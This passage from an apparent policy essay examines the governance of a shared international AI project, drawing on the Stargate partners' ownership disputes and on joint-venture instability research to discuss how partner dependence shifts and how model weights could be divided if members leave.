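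Approving frontier training outside the project isn't on the list either. Read literally, the draft lets the United States approve its own outside project and block any attempt to enforce the treaty against it. The listed decisions are only examples, so the founders could add to them, but they would have to do so before signing because a later amendment would need American consent.

The whole treaty is also meant to be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the members couldn't agree on permanent terms, the country that benefited most from the temporary ones would have little reason to compromise.

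### How Stargate's partners got around their dispute

Stargate shows how AI companies handled a deadlock over data centres. In January 2025 OpenAI announced a company that would invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Its first shareholders were to be OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. According to OpenAI's *Announcing the Stargate Project*, SoftBank would be responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. This division of responsibility resembled the split control that worked well in Korean joint ventures.

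Six months later, the new company hadn't completed any data-centre deals. Brown and Jin (2025), in *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*, reported that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about important terms, including where to build. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* cited a report by The Information that the venture still had no staff and was developing no data centres. Three people involved in the venture said that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had argued over responsibilities and how to structure their collaboration. All three companies declined to comment.

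Yet in September 2025 SoftBank (2025) announced five new sites and nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity, and described Stargate as ahead of schedule. Both accounts can be true, because the partners were by then making separate deals under the Stargate name. In July OpenAI and Oracle had agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts without SoftBank, and reportedly to share any cost overruns or savings.

The clearest dispute over control concerned a site in Milam County, Texas. Wallstreetcn's *A year after the White House press conference* (2026), another summary of The Information's report, reports that OpenAI wanted the site to be the first data centre it built itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. After OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan, the two companies agreed that a SoftBank subsidiary would own the site. OpenAI would lease it long-term and control the design, including the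 chip layout, cooling and power supply.

OpenAI then moved further from joint ownership. In April 2026 it preferred to lease capacity and described Stargate as an umbrella term, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*). In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from the same SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

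Disagreement between the partners contributed to the delay, but lenders also refused to finance data centres that OpenAI would own, because it was making large losses. The partners resolved their dispute largely by giving up joint ownership, so that one company owned each site and another used it under a contract. In the meantime, OpenAI could also buy capacity from Amazon and Google.

A pooled project could lease its data centres in the same way, which would give its members fewer things to argue about. Leasing wouldn't work for the central bargain of a US–China laboratory, because no third party can sell either government assurance that the other isn't pulling ahead.

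### When one parent no longer needs the other

OpenAI had other suppliers from the beginning, whereas in many joint ventures a parent gains an alternative by learning to do its partner's part. Inkpen and Beamish (1997), in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures*, built a theory around this. They define instability as a major change in the partners' relationship that at least one of them didn't plan and considers premature. It becomes likely when one parent has learned enough to stop depending on the other, because the original bargain is then obsolete. They focus on foreign companies that need a local partner's knowledge of the country and gradually acquire it.

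A joint venture can become unstable while its business is doing well. Suppose a foreign company could earn 20 alone, its local partner could earn 10 alone, and together they earn 100. If they split the extra 70 equally, the foreign company receives 55 and the partner 45. A few years later, the foreign company's managers understand the local market and could earn 70 without help. Working together now adds only 20, so under the same equal split the foreign company can demand 80 and leave its partner with 20. If it could earn 95 alone, the two would earn 105 apart and only 100 together, so they would do better to separate.

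Local partners learn too, and Nakamura (2005), in *Joint venture instability, learning and the relative bargaining power*, found that their learning affected how partners divided ownership of ventures in Japan after the Second World War. Research by their whole industry also strengthened the local parents' position. Ventures between competitors are especially fragile. In a study of 186 ventures that Beamish and Lupton describe, rivalry and the threat of opportunism shortened the ventures' lives, although US–Japanese ventures outlasted those between two American companies. In another study, of 92 ventures, partners with longer relationships and more ties to each other were less likely to separate, but strong competition in their industry cancelled out this effect.

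A parent can delay obsolescence by continuing to contribute something new. Volkswagen's venture with SAIC began in 1984, and in 2024 the two companies extended it to 2040. SAIC had learned a lot by then, but Volkswagen had kept supplying new models. Dependence can also reverse. In 2023 Volkswagen agreed to buy about 5 per cent of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, partly to use its electric-car technology.

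In an AI project, a parent that holds the weights can run the current model without its partner. It would still want the next model, since a copied one keeps its lead for only a few months. The less able it is to train that next model alone, the more it depends on the partner. The cost of training gives the bridge powers a strong reason to stay together, because none of them can easily pay for a frontier run. Cost would do little to keep the United States and China together, since each could afford a run if they thought their security was at stake.

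Dependence on chips lasts longer, and it is unequal. By the October 2025 count, the United States had almost five times as much AI computing power as China. A Chinese parent would need new chips as its first ones aged, while the United States would have less need of China's supplies. In an allied project, the United States would also depend on others, because it couldn't quickly replace Dutch lithography machines. The suppliers could keep their influence by delivering equipment in stages, much as Volkswagen kept supplying new models.

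Each parent would also depend on the other's researchers, at least at first. Working together would reduce this dependence by spreading their knowledge, which is what Goldstein and Salib want. Automation could reduce it further. If models come to do most of the research, a parent with plenty of chips can run more automated researchers and needs its partner's human researchers less. A bargain that looked equal when people did the research could then shift quickly towards the United States, even if neither side had broken a promise or hidden anything.

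Each government would still need assurance that the other was holding back. A carmaker can learn its partner's methods and then do without the partner, but neither government can learn to replace the other's restraint. In that respect, a US–China laboratory is less exposed to Inkpen and Beamish's mechanism than a car venture is, but only as long as both governments fear a race.

### Dividing the model

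Companies that end a joint venture usually keep the business intact, because half a factory is rarely useful. One parent buys the other's shares, or both sell to someone else. Some contracts let either parent name a price at which the other must choose to buy or sell. A parent that names too low a price may have to sell its own half at that price, so it has a reason to name a fair one. The method favours the richer parent, and it would not work between two rival governments, because neither would sell its half of a frontier model to the other.

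The governments wouldn't have to sell, since each could leave with a complete copy of the weights, the code and the research records. An AI project would therefore be much easier to divide than a factory, but a break-up couldn't put the governments back where they started. A carmaker that leaves a venture can stop sending engines and withdraw permission to use its designs, though it can't erase what its partner has learned. A government could promise to delete its copy of the weights, but the other would have no reliable way to check that no copies remained.

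Easy division also makes it easier to leave. A member could join, wait for a strong model and leave with it. The founders could prevent this by keeping the weights inside the project and giving members access only as users. Members would then lose the model if they left, which would give them a reason to stay, but they would also be more exposed to the host state. In a US–China laboratory where each country runs its own version on its own chips, the founders would probably have to accept that both could leave with a copy.

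Forethought's plan would divide the key to the weights among nine founders, any six of whom could unlock them. If three left and refused to help, all six remaining founders would have to agree, so each would have a veto. If four did, the other five couldn't open a backup. The remaining members could unlock the weights before the others left and divide a new key among themselves, but the old shares would still open any copy encrypted with the old key. The draft treaty has no procedure for withdrawal. A country that left and trained large models without permission would be cut out of AI-related trade, which would be a serious threat to New Zealand but a much weaker one to the United States.

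An equal division of the files wouldn't keep the parents equal for long. Suppose they separated in the middle of a training run and each took the latest checkpoint. By the October 2025 count, if each could use all of its country's computing power, a run that took the United States 30 days would take China about 140. The parent with fewer chips would therefore want the contract to divide future chip deliveries as well as the model. That term would be hard to enforce after a break-up, because the other parent would be supplying chips to a declared competitor.

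Each country could also look for weaknesses in the base model that the other still used. Both would therefore want to replace it quickly, which would add to the pressure to race. Goldstein and Salib might answer that the two countries would at least start level, so neither would yet have a reason to strike first. This would give some protection in the first weeks, but the difference in computing power would soon erode it.

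A notice period could give both governments time to prepare for the separation. Companies often agree on several months so that customers and suppliers can adjust. In an AI project, a government planning to leave would expect its partner to restrict its access as soon as it gave notice, so it would have a reason to copy everything first. The founders could reduce that incentive by guaranteeing both sides the same access until the last day and pausing large training runs as soon as either gave notice. Each government would still have to trust the other to apply the pause to its work at home.
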